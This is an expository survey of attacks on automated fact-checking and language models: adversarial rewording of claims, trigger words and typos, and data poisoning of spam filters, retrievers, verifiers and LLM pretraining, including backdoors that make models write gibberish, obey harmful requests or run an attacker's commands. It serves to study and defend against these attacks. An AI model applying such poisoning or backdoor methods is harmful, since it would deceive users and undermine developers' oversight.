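Every certificate against synonym swaps depends on the list of permitted synonyms. An attacker can get around a short list by using a paraphrase that isn't on it, but a long list may extend the guarantee to texts whose correct label has changed. For example, a fact-checking model certified to treat "kid" and "girl" as interchangeable would have to accept a report that a kid was running as evidence that a girl was running.

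## Reworded claims that mislead fact-checkers

People who spread misinformation choose how to word it, so they can attack an automated fact-checker without access to its model or evidence. They reword a claim until the system returns the wrong verdict. Researchers also write new claims meant to fool these systems, sometimes with new evidence to match, to test whether they compare the claim with the evidence.

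### Keeping track of the correct verdict

Changing one word in a claim can reverse the correct verdict. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) uses the claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*. The evidence refutes it, because Peter Yates directed the film and D'Antoni produced it. The rewording "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt" is still Refuted, but the negation "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is Supported. Both sentences are fair tests if the attacker labels each one correctly.

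Thorne and Vlachos wrote 65 such rules for common sentence patterns in FEVER. Of these, 23 keep the label and 42 negate the claim. Six fact-checking systems, including the four best from the 2018 competition, lost 11 to 29 points of accuracy on the new claims. Fixed rules can produce wrong labels. One turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born" and swaps the labels Supported and Refuted. If the original claim named the wrong birthplace, both sentences are false, but the rule labels the second one Supported.

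An attacker who rewords a false claim to get it past a fact-checker has to keep it false. Cen (2026), in *AtomEval*, gives the example of a claim that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, when the evidence gives 2007. One language model's rewrite changed the date to 2007, so it no longer made the false claim. Annotators judged 217 of 420 rewrites invalid. In a larger test, Cen used a program to discard invalid rewrites. The most successful attack had been to have the model Mistral 7B change a claim's style, and its success rate fell from 55.8 to 33.5 percent. An attack in which another model left information out fell only from 55.5 to 52.0 percent and became the most effective. The program makes mistakes, so the corrected rates are estimates.

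### Building, breaking and repairing systems

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition with three phases. "Builders" submitted fact-checking systems, "breakers" wrote claims to make those systems fail, and "fixers" used half of those claims to improve a system. The organizers kept the other half for the final test. Each breaking team could submit up to 1,000 claims, divided equally among the three labels. Twice a day, teams could test 50 claims on eight systems, but they saw only the resulting FEVER scores.

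The organizers checked the claims by hand, since a team could otherwise do well by mislabeling its own claims. They scored each team *a* by its potency:

$$\text{Potency}(a) = c_a \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \left(1 - f_{s,a}\right)$$

Here *c_a* is the share of the team's claims that were grammatical, correctly labeled and within the guidelines, and *f* is the FEVER score of system *s* on the team's claims. The table shows both factors in percent.

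| Breaking team | Correct claims | Average error | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niewinski and colleagues | 84.8 | 78.8 | 66.8 |
| Hidey and colleagues | 81.4 | 68.5 | 55.8 |
| Kim and Allan | 64.7 | 79.7 | 51.5 |
| Organizers' fixed rules | 82.3 | 60.3 | 49.7 |

The systems made the most errors on Kim and Allan's claims, but the team dropped to third place because more than a third of its claims were faulty. Potency also includes errors that the attack did not cause. The same eight systems averaged a FEVER score of about 58 percent on ordinary FEVER claims, so unaltered claims would already produce an average error of about 42 percent.

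*DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) describes multi-hop claims, which the team made by adding a detail that a system can check only on a second Wikipedia page. For instance, they extended a claim about the film *The Nice Guys* with the words "directed by a Danish screenwriter known for the film Lethal Weapon". A system must work out that this refers to Shane Black and then find Black's page. Systems get little practice at this on FEVER, since 83 percent of its Supported and Refuted development claims need only one piece of evidence. An earlier system by two members of the team found all the evidence for 86 percent of claims that needed one sentence, but for only 17 percent of those that needed two. In the competition, systems failed on 88 percent of the Supported multi-hop claims and 93 percent of the Refuted ones.

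For date arithmetic, the team replaced "in 2001" with phrases such as "4 years before 2005" or "before 2008". Because "before 2008" is less specific, it may change the label. For example, the claim that a 2003 film came out in 2001 is false, but the claim that it came out before 2008 is true. Other claims required comparing dates from two pages, such as whether the first governor of the Indiana Territory lived to see it become a state. Systems failed on 98 percent of the Supported and Refuted claims of this kind.

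Hidey and colleagues tested claims about people who share a name with someone else on Wikipedia, such as the actor Patrick Stewart. These claims were easier for the systems, which failed on half of them.

In *TMLab*, the winning team of Niewinski, Pszona and Janicka (2019) aimed to break most of the competing systems. They gave text from two linked Wikipedia pages to an adapted version of the language model GPT-2, which wrote claims combining facts from both. People then labeled the claims and added the evidence.

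Every system except the organizers' weak baseline had a FEVER score at least 20 points lower on the breakers' claims than on ordinary claims. The best score on ordinary claims was 68.5 percent, but the same system scored 35.8 percent on the breakers' claims. The most resilient system scored 37.3 percent on the breakers' claims, although it scored only 57.4 percent on ordinary ones. Only Hidey and colleagues entered a repaired system, which raised their score on the breakers' claims from 32.9 to 36.6 percent.

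### Missing evidence and misread evidence

A reworded claim can stop the retriever from finding the evidence or lead the verifier to misjudge evidence the retriever has found. The FEVER score alone does not separate these failures. In one of Kim and Allan's attacks, systems had to compare the areas of regions through a chain of other regions. They gave the right label for 16 percent of these claims but never returned complete evidence with it, so their FEVER score was zero. Paraphrases by Niewinski's team also produced a FEVER score of zero, although 43 percent of the labels were right. However, there were only nine claims, and random guessing among three labels would get about a third right.

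Hidey and colleagues measured both steps before and after their repair. "Evidence found" is the percentage of claims for which the system retrieved the required evidence.

| Type of claim | Evidence found, before → after | Correct labels, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Two claims joined by "and" | 92.0 → 92.0 | 17.0 → 40.7 |
| Date arithmetic | 79.6 → 79.6 | 31.0 → 53.5 |
| Ambiguous names | 62.5 → 79.2 | 70.8 → 79.2 |
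| Multi-hop | 29.1 → 45.4 | 55.8 → 33.7 |
| Multi-hop with dates | 10.3 → 13.8 | 3.3 → 3.3 |

When claims were joined together or required date arithmetic, the system usually had the right evidence sentences but chose the wrong label. A simple rule fixed many of the date errors by converting phrases like "3 years after 2009" to 2012 and comparing that year with the date in the evidence.

Multi-hop claims mainly caused retrieval failures, but the repaired system found more evidence and gave fewer correct labels. Before the repair, 36 of the 55.8 points of label accuracy came from correct Supported or Refuted verdicts without complete evidence. Afterwards, only 16 points did, while the FEVER score fell only from 19.8 to 17.4 percent. Most of the correct labels the system lost were therefore ones it had given without complete evidence.

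Rewording a claim can make evidence harder to find without changing the claim's meaning. In a 2021 experiment cited by Liu and colleagues, Kim and others used a language model trained on dialogue to rewrite FEVER claims in conversational English. The recall of one retriever, WikiAPI, fell from 90 to 72.2 percent. A better verifier could not make up for this loss, because it would never receive the missing evidence.

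Systems that search the web face the same problem. Wei and colleagues describe attacks that paraphrase a claim to change the system's search queries, and therefore the evidence it finds. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) also change only the claim to attack language models that search for evidence.

Retrieval is often weak even without an attack. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested systems on four datasets about science, climate and general news. The verifiers were 14 to 22 points more accurate when they used evidence chosen by human annotators instead of evidence the systems had retrieved.

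### When the claim gives away the verdict

A verifier can also skip the evidence and guess from the claim's wording. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER claims without any evidence. It chose the right label 61.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for always giving the same answer. To find out why, they looked for phrases *w* that are both common and closely tied to a label *l*:

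$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The logarithm measures how much more often the label occurs when the phrase is present, and *p*(*w*, *l*) gives more weight to frequent phrases. The phrases most strongly associated with the Refuted label were mostly negations. In the training data, Refuted claims contained 83 percent of the occurrences of "did not" and 88 percent of the occurrences of "failed to."

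The model might instead have known some of the facts, so Schuster and colleagues also trained a simpler claim-only model, once with ordinary word vectors and once with random ones, which contain no knowledge from other texts. It reached 54.1 percent with random vectors, only 3.2 points less than with ordinary ones, so wording was the more important cause.

A verifier that can classify claims accurately without evidence may still use evidence when it has some. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model reached 61.5 percent accuracy from FEVER claims alone and 88.9 percent with evidence. Measuring how much a verifier depends on a claim's wording requires a test in which the wording does not help predict the verdict.

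Schuster and colleagues built such a test, the Symmetric test set. They took a claim with its evidence and wrote a second pair that stated a contrary fact but had the same label. They then combined each claim with each piece of evidence. One example uses the actor Tim Roth:

| | Evidence: Roth is English | Evidence: Roth is American |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: Roth is English** | Supported | Refuted |
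| **Claim: Roth is American** | Refuted | Supported |

The dataset contains 956 claim-evidence pairs built from 239 original pairs. Each claim appears once with each label, so a model that reads only the claims gets exactly half right. Two people checked 285 of the pairs and agreed with the labels in 94 percent of cases.

Three models trained on FEVER were 23 to 28 percentage points less accurate on the newly written pairs than on ordinary Supported and Refuted claims. Accuracy fell from 81.8 to 58.7 percent for the verifier from the winning 2018 system, from 86.2 to 58.3 percent for BERT, and from 80.8 to 55.9 percent for a third model. These scores are not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

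Many of the new pairs contradict real facts, so some of the drop may also have occurred because BERT sometimes relied on what it had learned from Wikipedia before its training on FEVER, rather than on evidence such as the statement that Roth is American. The test counts that as an error because a verifier has to follow new evidence when facts change. For example, Schuster and colleagues mention the claim that Simona Halep had failed to ever win Wimbledon, which was true until Halep won in July 2019.

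Schuster and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by giving some training examples more weight. Example *i* gets an extra weight *α_i*, so it counts 1 + *α_i* times in training. The bias of phrase *w* toward label *c* is the weighted share of claims containing the phrase that have the label:

$$b_w^c = \frac{\sum_{i:\, w \in x_i,\, y_i = c} (1+\alpha_i)}{\sum_{i:\, w \in x_i} (1+\alpha_i)}$$

A program chooses weights that keep the largest of these shares low for each phrase, and it penalizes very large weights. Suppose 83 of 100 claims with "did not" are labeled Refuted. Counting each of the other 17 about nine times lowers the weighted share of Refuted claims to 35 percent, the share Schuster and colleagues reached for this phrase across the training data.

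Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs from 58.3 to 61.6 percent and lowered it on ordinary claims from 86.2 to 84.6 percent. Some loss on ordinary claims is expected, since the same shortcuts work there. But the small gain on the new pairs suggests that removing the obvious phrases does not make a model rely on evidence.

Later methods use a second model to find the shortcuts. A product of experts runs a claim-only model alongside the verifier during training and multiplies their probabilities. If the claim-only model already gives the right label a high probability, the verifier learns little from that example, so it learns mostly from claims whose wording is unhelpful or misleading. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a gain of 9.8 points on the Symmetric test from this method. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the claim-only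 model with a small, weak model, so developers don't need to know the bias in advance, and reports a gain of about 5 points.

The problem extends beyond FEVER and English. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote similar pairs for a Chinese dataset, and a strong Chinese model's accuracy fell from 86.7 to 57.8 percent. On ClimateCheck, a dataset of climate claims from social media, Usmanova and colleagues found that two models trained only on claims were more accurate than the language models and leading fact-checking systems that used retrieved evidence.

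### Trigger words in fluent claims

If a verifier associates certain words with a verdict, an attacker can add those words to a claim to get that verdict. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, searched for one-word triggers that change a FEVER verifier's verdict. The verifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.938 on Supported claims. Adding one of the ten best triggers for turning Supported into Refuted lowered it to 0.060 on average.

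Much of this success was not genuine, because eight of the 18 best triggers across all pairs of labels were negations such as "nobody" and "nothing", which can make Refuted the correct verdict. The team therefore added a second goal to the search, rewarding words that keep the new claim similar in meaning to the old one. With this change, just one of the 18 best triggers was a negation, and the score for Supported claims fell only to 0.702.

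Adding a word to the front of a claim also makes it read badly, so Atanasova and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write complete claims from a piece of evidence and a few triggers. They generated 156 claims using the triggers that preserve meaning, and people labeled them. The verifier scored 0.635 on these claims, compared with 0.866 on the original ones. It misclassified "Cyprus is a major tourist destination", although the evidence contained those exact words. Other claims were poor tests, such as one saying that Uganda is "against" the African Great Lakes region.

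### Typing errors and language models

Language models that judge claims by following instructions aren't fine-tuned on FEVER, so they don't learn its shortcuts that way, but small edits can still mislead them. *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) applied 17 kinds of changes to FEVER claims, including typing errors, synonyms, and numbers in place of letters. It tested a BERT model trained on FEVER and three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every model received evidence with each claim, so the experiment measured judgment, not retrieval. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of Mistral 7B, which saw a few solved examples in its prompt.

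| Change to the claim | BERT | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 83.8 |
| "do not" becomes "don't" | 81.4 | 81.9 |
| Adjacent characters swapped as a typing error | 75.0 | 78.2 |
| "and true is true" added three times | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Words in random order | 73.2 | 59.9 |
| Look-alike characters, higher setting | 70.9 | 69.7 |
| Numbers or symbols for letters, higher setting | 48.7 | 43.0 |

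BERT's results need some caution because its accuracy also fell to about 82 percent when the program expanded contractions or wrote numbers as words, although many claims contain neither. These similar losses probably share a cause, perhaps a difference in how the altered test sets were prepared, so the drop below about 82 percent is a better guide to the harm a particular edit does than the full drop.

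The most damaging changes are the least suitable as hidden attacks, because readers notice spellings like "M3xican" and shuffling words can change a claim's meaning. Ordinary typing errors are more worrying because they require no skill or access to the model and leave the meaning clear.

In the examples that Mamta and Cocarascu show, replacing letters with look-alike characters often changes a verdict from Supported or Refuted to Not Enough Information. That change may be enough for someone who only wants to keep a "false" label off a post.

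### Defenses against altered claims

Liu and colleagues count 38 attacks on claims and only three defenses, which together address 10 of the attacks. Hidey and colleagues' repaired system addresses seven of those 10. Besides the date rule, it ranks Wikipedia pages by how well they fit both the claim and the pages it has already chosen. It then selects evidence sentences one at a time and predicts a verdict after each, so it can change its verdict from Not Enough Information to Refuted when a second sentence supplies the missing evidence.

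The second defense, AdMIRaL, also covers multi-hop claims. It searches for evidence in steps, scoring pages and sentences together, and stops when a logic-based component finds the evidence sufficient. It retrieved much more of the evidence for Hidey and colleagues' claims.

The third, CLEVER, trains one model on claims alone and another on claims with evidence. To check a new claim, it subtracts the first model's output from the second's, which leaves mainly the contribution of the evidence. CLEVER was designed to counter dataset bias, but it also raised BERT's accuracy by about 10 points on Supported and Refuted claims that attackers had reworded.

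The count of 10 includes attacks that still work. Hidey and colleagues' system counts as a defense against multi-hop claims with dates, but it labeled only 3.3 percent of them correctly, and its FEVER score on them was zero. Kim and Allan's comparisons of areas have no defense.

Training on altered claims helps most against changes that follow a fixed pattern. When Mamta and Cocarascu added altered claims to BERT's training data, its accuracy on claims where numbers or symbols replaced letters rose from 48.7 to 77.1 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary claims fell by about one point. Training on swapped characters did not help. For Mistral, they put altered examples in the prompt, which helped against symbols and shuffled words but made it worse at handling repeated letters and several other small errors.

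## Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data can influence its outputs without changing anything it reads later. Training adjusts the parameters θ in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss *L* on a batch of examples *B*:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(B_t;\, \theta_t)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A planted example in the batch contributes to the gradient, so it shifts the parameters toward producing the label or text the attacker chose. One such shift changes little, but many similar ones can change how the finished model behaves.

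A planted training example keeps its effect after someone deletes it, unlike a poisoned passage in a corpus. The developer has to retrain the model without the example, or continue training on clean data and hope the effect fades. But the attacker often has to act without knowing anything about the model, and can't correct a failed attempt once training has ended.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025) sorts poisoning attacks by their goal. An availability attack makes the model perform worse overall. A targeted attack causes errors only on particular inputs. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, so ordinary tests rarely reveal it. Attackers may give their planted examples false labels, or change only the text and keep the labels correct. The second method, called a clean-label attack, is harder to spot.

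### Spam filters that learn from spam

Statistical spam filters learned from the messages that users marked as spam, so spammers were writing part of the training data. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, described how a spammer could exploit this. A simplified filter compares the share of spam that contains a word, *s_w*, with the share of legitimate mail that contains it, *h_w*:

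$$p(\text{spam} \mid w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

Suppose "meeting" appears in 2 of 1,000 spam messages and 60 of 1,000 legitimate ones. The formula gives 0.03, so the word is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. If a spammer then sends 300 messages containing "meeting" and the user marks them all as spam, the value rises to 0.79, and real invitations may end up in the spam folder.

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that Stern and colleagues added common English words to the spam they used for training and testing. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in another.

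*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) showed that an attacker with access to 1 percent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A targeted version stopped victims from receiving specific emails. One of the paper's defenses measures how each message affects the filter and leaves harmful ones out of training. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) noted the similarity to the 2004 attack and reported not having seen spammers use it.

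### A trigger phrase that the planted examples never mention

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows that poisoned training data can turn a phrase people already use into a trigger. An evasion attack, by contrast, has to insert its trigger words into the text that the classifier reads. The paper's main example is a sentiment classifier that learns to label any sentence about the film *James Bond: No Time to Die* as positive. In a fact-checker, the trigger might be a politician's name, which would push every claim containing it toward Supported.

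The simple method is to plant negative sentences about the film with the label "positive". Fifty of them, in a training set of 67,439 examples, were enough to make the classifier call all 100 negative test sentences about the film positive. But a developer who noticed the problem could search the training data for the film's title and delete them. The team therefore looked for planted examples *D_p* that have the same effect without sharing a single token with the title:

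$$\min_{D_p} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(D_{\text{adv}};\, \theta^*\big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_p;\, \theta\big)$$

The developer trains a model on clean and planted data together, and the attacker's loss is low when that model labels negative sentences about a particular film as positive. Finding the best planted examples exactly would require training a new model for every candidate, so Wallace and colleagues approximated training with a single step. The gradient through that step estimates how replacing one word in a planted example would affect the trained model. The search began with mislabeled sentences about the film and replaced words until none of the film's title remained. It averaged over several models so that the examples would also work on a model whose parameters the attacker had never seen.

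The planted sentences are close to gibberish. One begins "j flows brilliantly", includes a complaint about a waste of time, and is labeled "positive". With 50 such examples, the classifier called 49 percent of the negative test sentences about the film positive, while its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 points, from 94.8 to 94.7 percent. A developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the attack. But the attack assumes some knowledge of the victim's data and model design, and it was weaker on a model that generates text. With 150 concealed examples, that model produced negative statements about the iPhone in nearly 20 percent of samples.

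Wallace and colleagues tried three defenses, and each has drawbacks. Stopping training early helps because the classifier learns the task faster than it learns the trigger, but this reduces accuracy somewhat, and the developer has no way to tell when to stop. A developer can also inspect sentences in descending order of perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model finds less probable. Reading the 622 highest-ranked sentences, about 9 percent of those to be inspected, turned up only 18 of the 50 planted ones, since real reviews contain odd sentences too. Sorting sentences by how close their vectors are to those of the misclassified sentences worked better, finding 42 of the 50 after 1,555 inspections, but this method only helps a developer who already knows the trigger phrase.

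### How many documents an attacker needs

Large language models learn from far more text than sentiment classifiers do, and researchers studying how to poison them had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, even 0.1 percent would be 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs grows with the size of the training data.

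They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest on half and on twice that amount. They tested each configuration with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models. The planted documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure success, they compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as noticeable damage to the text.

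The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Extra clean text probably also does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents, because clean text almost never contains the trigger.

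Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviors. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. In the Llama experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success when the number of planted examples stayed the same.

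The main experiment tested a very simple behavior, producing gibberish. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that researchers can measure this directly after pretraining, whereas they can measure a behavior such as writing vulnerable code only after further training. It leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. Anthropic also argues that attackers' main obstacle is getting material into the training data, rather than producing enough documents, because someone who could guarantee that one web page is included could simply make the page longer.

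Work from 2026 suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the behavior being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model in 161 runs to plant a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. The number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, and success became common only from about 1,000. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted documents in pretraining data so that an agent would later run an attacker's command. With a rare trigger and 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts, even though the attack counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked.

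After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive this stage, though the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened during further training on clean text. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data and measured how often the attack still worked after all later training. When the trigger was a company name in a file path, it succeeded on 13.1 percent of prompts with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9 percent with 1.7 billion parameters and 92.7 percent with 4 billion.

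*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite relationship with model size. It planted comments in public discussions to make models prefer one entity over another. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15 percent. The two results don't necessarily conflict. A general preference can affect many ordinary answers, which gives clean training more chances to correct it, while a backdoor stays inactive unless its trigger appears.

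### Retrievers with a backdoor

A retriever also learns from data, so an attacker can teach it to prefer certain passages. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) used grammatical errors as the trigger in *Whispers in Grammars*. A poisoned retriever works normally on grammatical questions but returns the attacker's passages when a question contains an error. Unlike a secret phrase, such errors appear in many real queries without the attacker's help.

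The attack exploits the contrastive loss that trains dense retrievers. For a question *q* with correct passage *p*, and a set of candidate passages *k_i* that the loss compares with it, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s(q,p)/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(s(q,k_i)/\tau)}$$

Here *s* is the similarity score and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates high scores from low ones. Training pulls the vectors of a question and its correct passage together and pushes the question's vector away from those of wrong passages, known as negatives. Long and colleagues inserted errors into both the question and its correct passage in 20 percent of the training pairs. The errors came from 27 categories found in student essays, such as wrong articles and verb forms. Each question was still paired with its correct passage, so this was a clean-label attack, but the retriever could now also match the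 pairs by their errors.

The attacker also has to poison the corpus, so that the backdoored retriever has the attacker's content to return. Long and colleagues put errors into 10,000 randomly chosen passages, or 0.048 percent of the 21 million in Wikipedia, and treated those passages as the attacker's content. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the poisoned retriever returned at least one of these passages in its top five.

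| Question set | Correct questions | Questions with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| WebQuestions | 0.3 | 12.5 |
| TREC | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| TriviaQA | 0.8 | 41.9 |
| SQuAD | 1.5 | 52.2 |

On questions without errors from Natural Questions, the poisoned retriever ranked the right passage in its top five 67.4 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for an ordinary retriever, a difference an operator would hardly notice. However, the main results don't include an ordinary retriever's performance on questions with errors, so they don't show exactly how much of the increase comes from the poisoned training.

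The choice of negatives strongly affects the backdoor. Many developers use "hard" negatives, passages that share keywords with the question but lack the answer, because they make a retriever more accurate. On WebQuestions, a retriever trained only with hard negatives returned a planted passage for 59.9 percent of questions with errors. The rate was only 3.5 percent when the negatives were the correct passages of other questions in the batch. Some of these in-batch negatives also contain planted errors, so training pushes questions with errors away from wrong passages with errors. When Long and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the poisoned passages from a mixture of both kinds of negatives, the rate rose from 10.3 to 50.1 percent.

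Poisoning a fifth of the training data and planting passages in the corpus requires far more access than most attackers are likely to have. The measure also covers only retrieval. In one example, a question about the height of an actor in *Harry Potter* returns an advertisement for a skirt. That would suit a spammer, but a language model may well ignore such a passage when it writes the answer. The operator can delete the advertisement, but the retriever will keep favoring new passages with similar errors until someone retrains it.

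A language model's probability scores did not distinguish the planted passages from ordinary ones, because the kinds of errors that activate the backdoor are common in real text. Rephrasing the user's question can remove these errors, but Long and colleagues consider this impractical because developers would have to set it up in advance and it may change the question's meaning. Their objection is less convincing for search systems that already correct users' spelling and grammar.

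### False evidence in a fact-checker's training data

The verifier in a fact-checking system learns from claims, evidence and known verdicts. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) poisoned the evidence and left the claims and verdicts unchanged. Their retriever selects the top *k* sentences for each claim. Their verifier, a classifier based on DeBERTa (a successor to BERT), learns to predict the verdict from the claim and these sentences.

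They used two datasets whose evidence comes from web reports. RAWFC has 1,612 training claims, about 248,000 evidence sentences and three verdicts (true, half true and false). LIAR-RAW has 10,065 training claims, about 627,000 evidence sentences and six verdicts, ranging from "pants on fire" to true. Gemma 3 12B, an open language model from Google, wrote five false or misleading sentences for every training claim. This added 8,060 sentences to RAWFC (3.1 percent of the enlarged collection) and 50,325 to LIAR-RAW (7.4 percent).

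The generated sentences support a wrong verdict by backing false claims, contradicting true ones and making half-true ones seem more true or more false than they are. For example, one true claim is that Amazon asked the public for donations to fund sick leave for contractors. One planted sentence states that the company helped only full-time corporate employees, and another states that internal audits found no such campaign. The planted sentences read like ordinary reporting and stay on the claim's topic, which helps the retriever find them.

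Only the training evidence contained planted sentences. The validation and test evidence was clean, so all of the loss of accuracy came from what the verifier had learned in training. It had repeatedly seen true claims, correctly labeled "true", next to sentences that contradicted them, and false claims, correctly labeled "false", next to sentences that supported them. A verifier trained this way probably learns to give evidence less weight or to interpret it backwards.

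The experiment therefore measures an availability attack, even though each sentence is meant to produce a particular wrong verdict. Qazi and colleagues report the overall loss in F1, not how often the verifier gave the verdict the attacker wanted. The results also don't show what would happen if false sentences reached a properly trained verifier.

To measure how much planted text the verifier learned from, they calculated the share of retrieved slots that it filled:

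$$\text{ARR} = \frac{1}{k\,|T|} \sum_{c \in T} \left| E_k(c) \cap A \right|$$

*T* is the set of training claims, *E_k*(*c*) contains the top *k* sentences for claim *c*, and *A* contains the planted sentences. The table gives this share, followed by the relative loss in F1 on the clean test set, both in percent. The two retrievers are Nomic, with 137 million parameters, and a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters.

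| Dataset and retriever | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 15.7 / 8.9 | 9.9 / 1.1 | 6.8 / 8.0 |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 8.1 / 15.2 | 11.6 / 4.6 | 17.4 / 12.3 |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 16.7 / 11.9 | 23.6 / 30.0 | 33.0 / 39.0 |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 17.4 / 24.0 | 25.1 / 40.3 | 35.2 / 46.9 |

In the worst case, planted sentences filled 35.2 percent of the retrieval slots and F1 fell from 0.280 to 0.148, a relative loss of 46.9 percent. The verifier then scored below the roughly 0.17 expected from random guessing among six equally common labels. Only 7.4 percent of the sentences were planted, but they filled a larger share of the slots because the attacker wrote five for each claim and the system retrieved ten.

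Each result in the table comes from a single random seed, and training the same verifier with another seed changes its score. The RAWFC results show no clear pattern. With Nomic, the verifier's score fell about as much when planted sentences filled 6.8 percent of the slots as when they filled 15.7 percent. Qazi and colleagues later ran five seeds to test defenses, and these runs measure the attack's effect more reliably. Average F1 on RAWFC fell by about 7 percent with either retriever, which is close to the variation between seeds. On LIAR-RAW it fell by 48 percent with Nomic and 50 percent with Qwen, far more than seed variation could explain.

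Qazi and colleagues attribute the larger loss on LIAR-RAW partly to its six labels, since a small shift is enough to produce a wrong verdict. They also argue that the planted sentences' high retrieval rate is more striking there because they compete with a larger collection. But they face less competition per claim, since LIAR-RAW has about 62 genuine sentences for each training claim and RAWFC has about 154. The datasets therefore differ both in their labels and in how heavily the attacker poisoned them, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

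### Finding the planted sentences and recovering accuracy

Qazi and colleagues also developed a filter called GLAD (Geometric-Lexical Adversarial Defense). It takes the top 20 sentences for a claim, scores how suspicious each one is and passes the 10 least suspicious to the verifier. In these experiments, GLAD could help only by cleaning the verifier's training evidence, because the test evidence contained no planted sentences.

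One part of the score uses the retriever's vectors. Genuine sentences about a claim should resemble one another, while a planted sentence resembles the claim but contradicts the other evidence. For sentence *e_i* with vector *v_i*, the filter computes the average similarity to the other *k* − 1 sentences and subtracts it from one:

$$S_{\text{geo}}(e_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

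The other part looks at vocabulary. The filter represents each sentence by its words and word pairs, with more weight on rare ones, and sorts the 20 sentences into three clusters. It assumes that the largest cluster, with center *c\**, is genuine. A sentence is suspicious if its vocabulary is far from that center or if its own cluster *C*(*e_i*) is small:

$$S_{\text{lex}}(e_i) = 0.6\, d_{\cos}(e_i, c^*) + 0.4 \left(1 - \frac{|C(e_i)|}{k}\right)$$

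For example, a sentence at distance 0.8 in a cluster of three scores 0.82, while one at distance 0.3 in a cluster of 14 scores 0.30. GLAD rescales both scores to a 0–1 range within each set of 20 sentences, then averages them.

| Dataset and retriever | F1, clean | F1, poisoned | F1, poisoned with GLAD | Planted sentences removed | Lost F1 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 | 85% | 138.8% |
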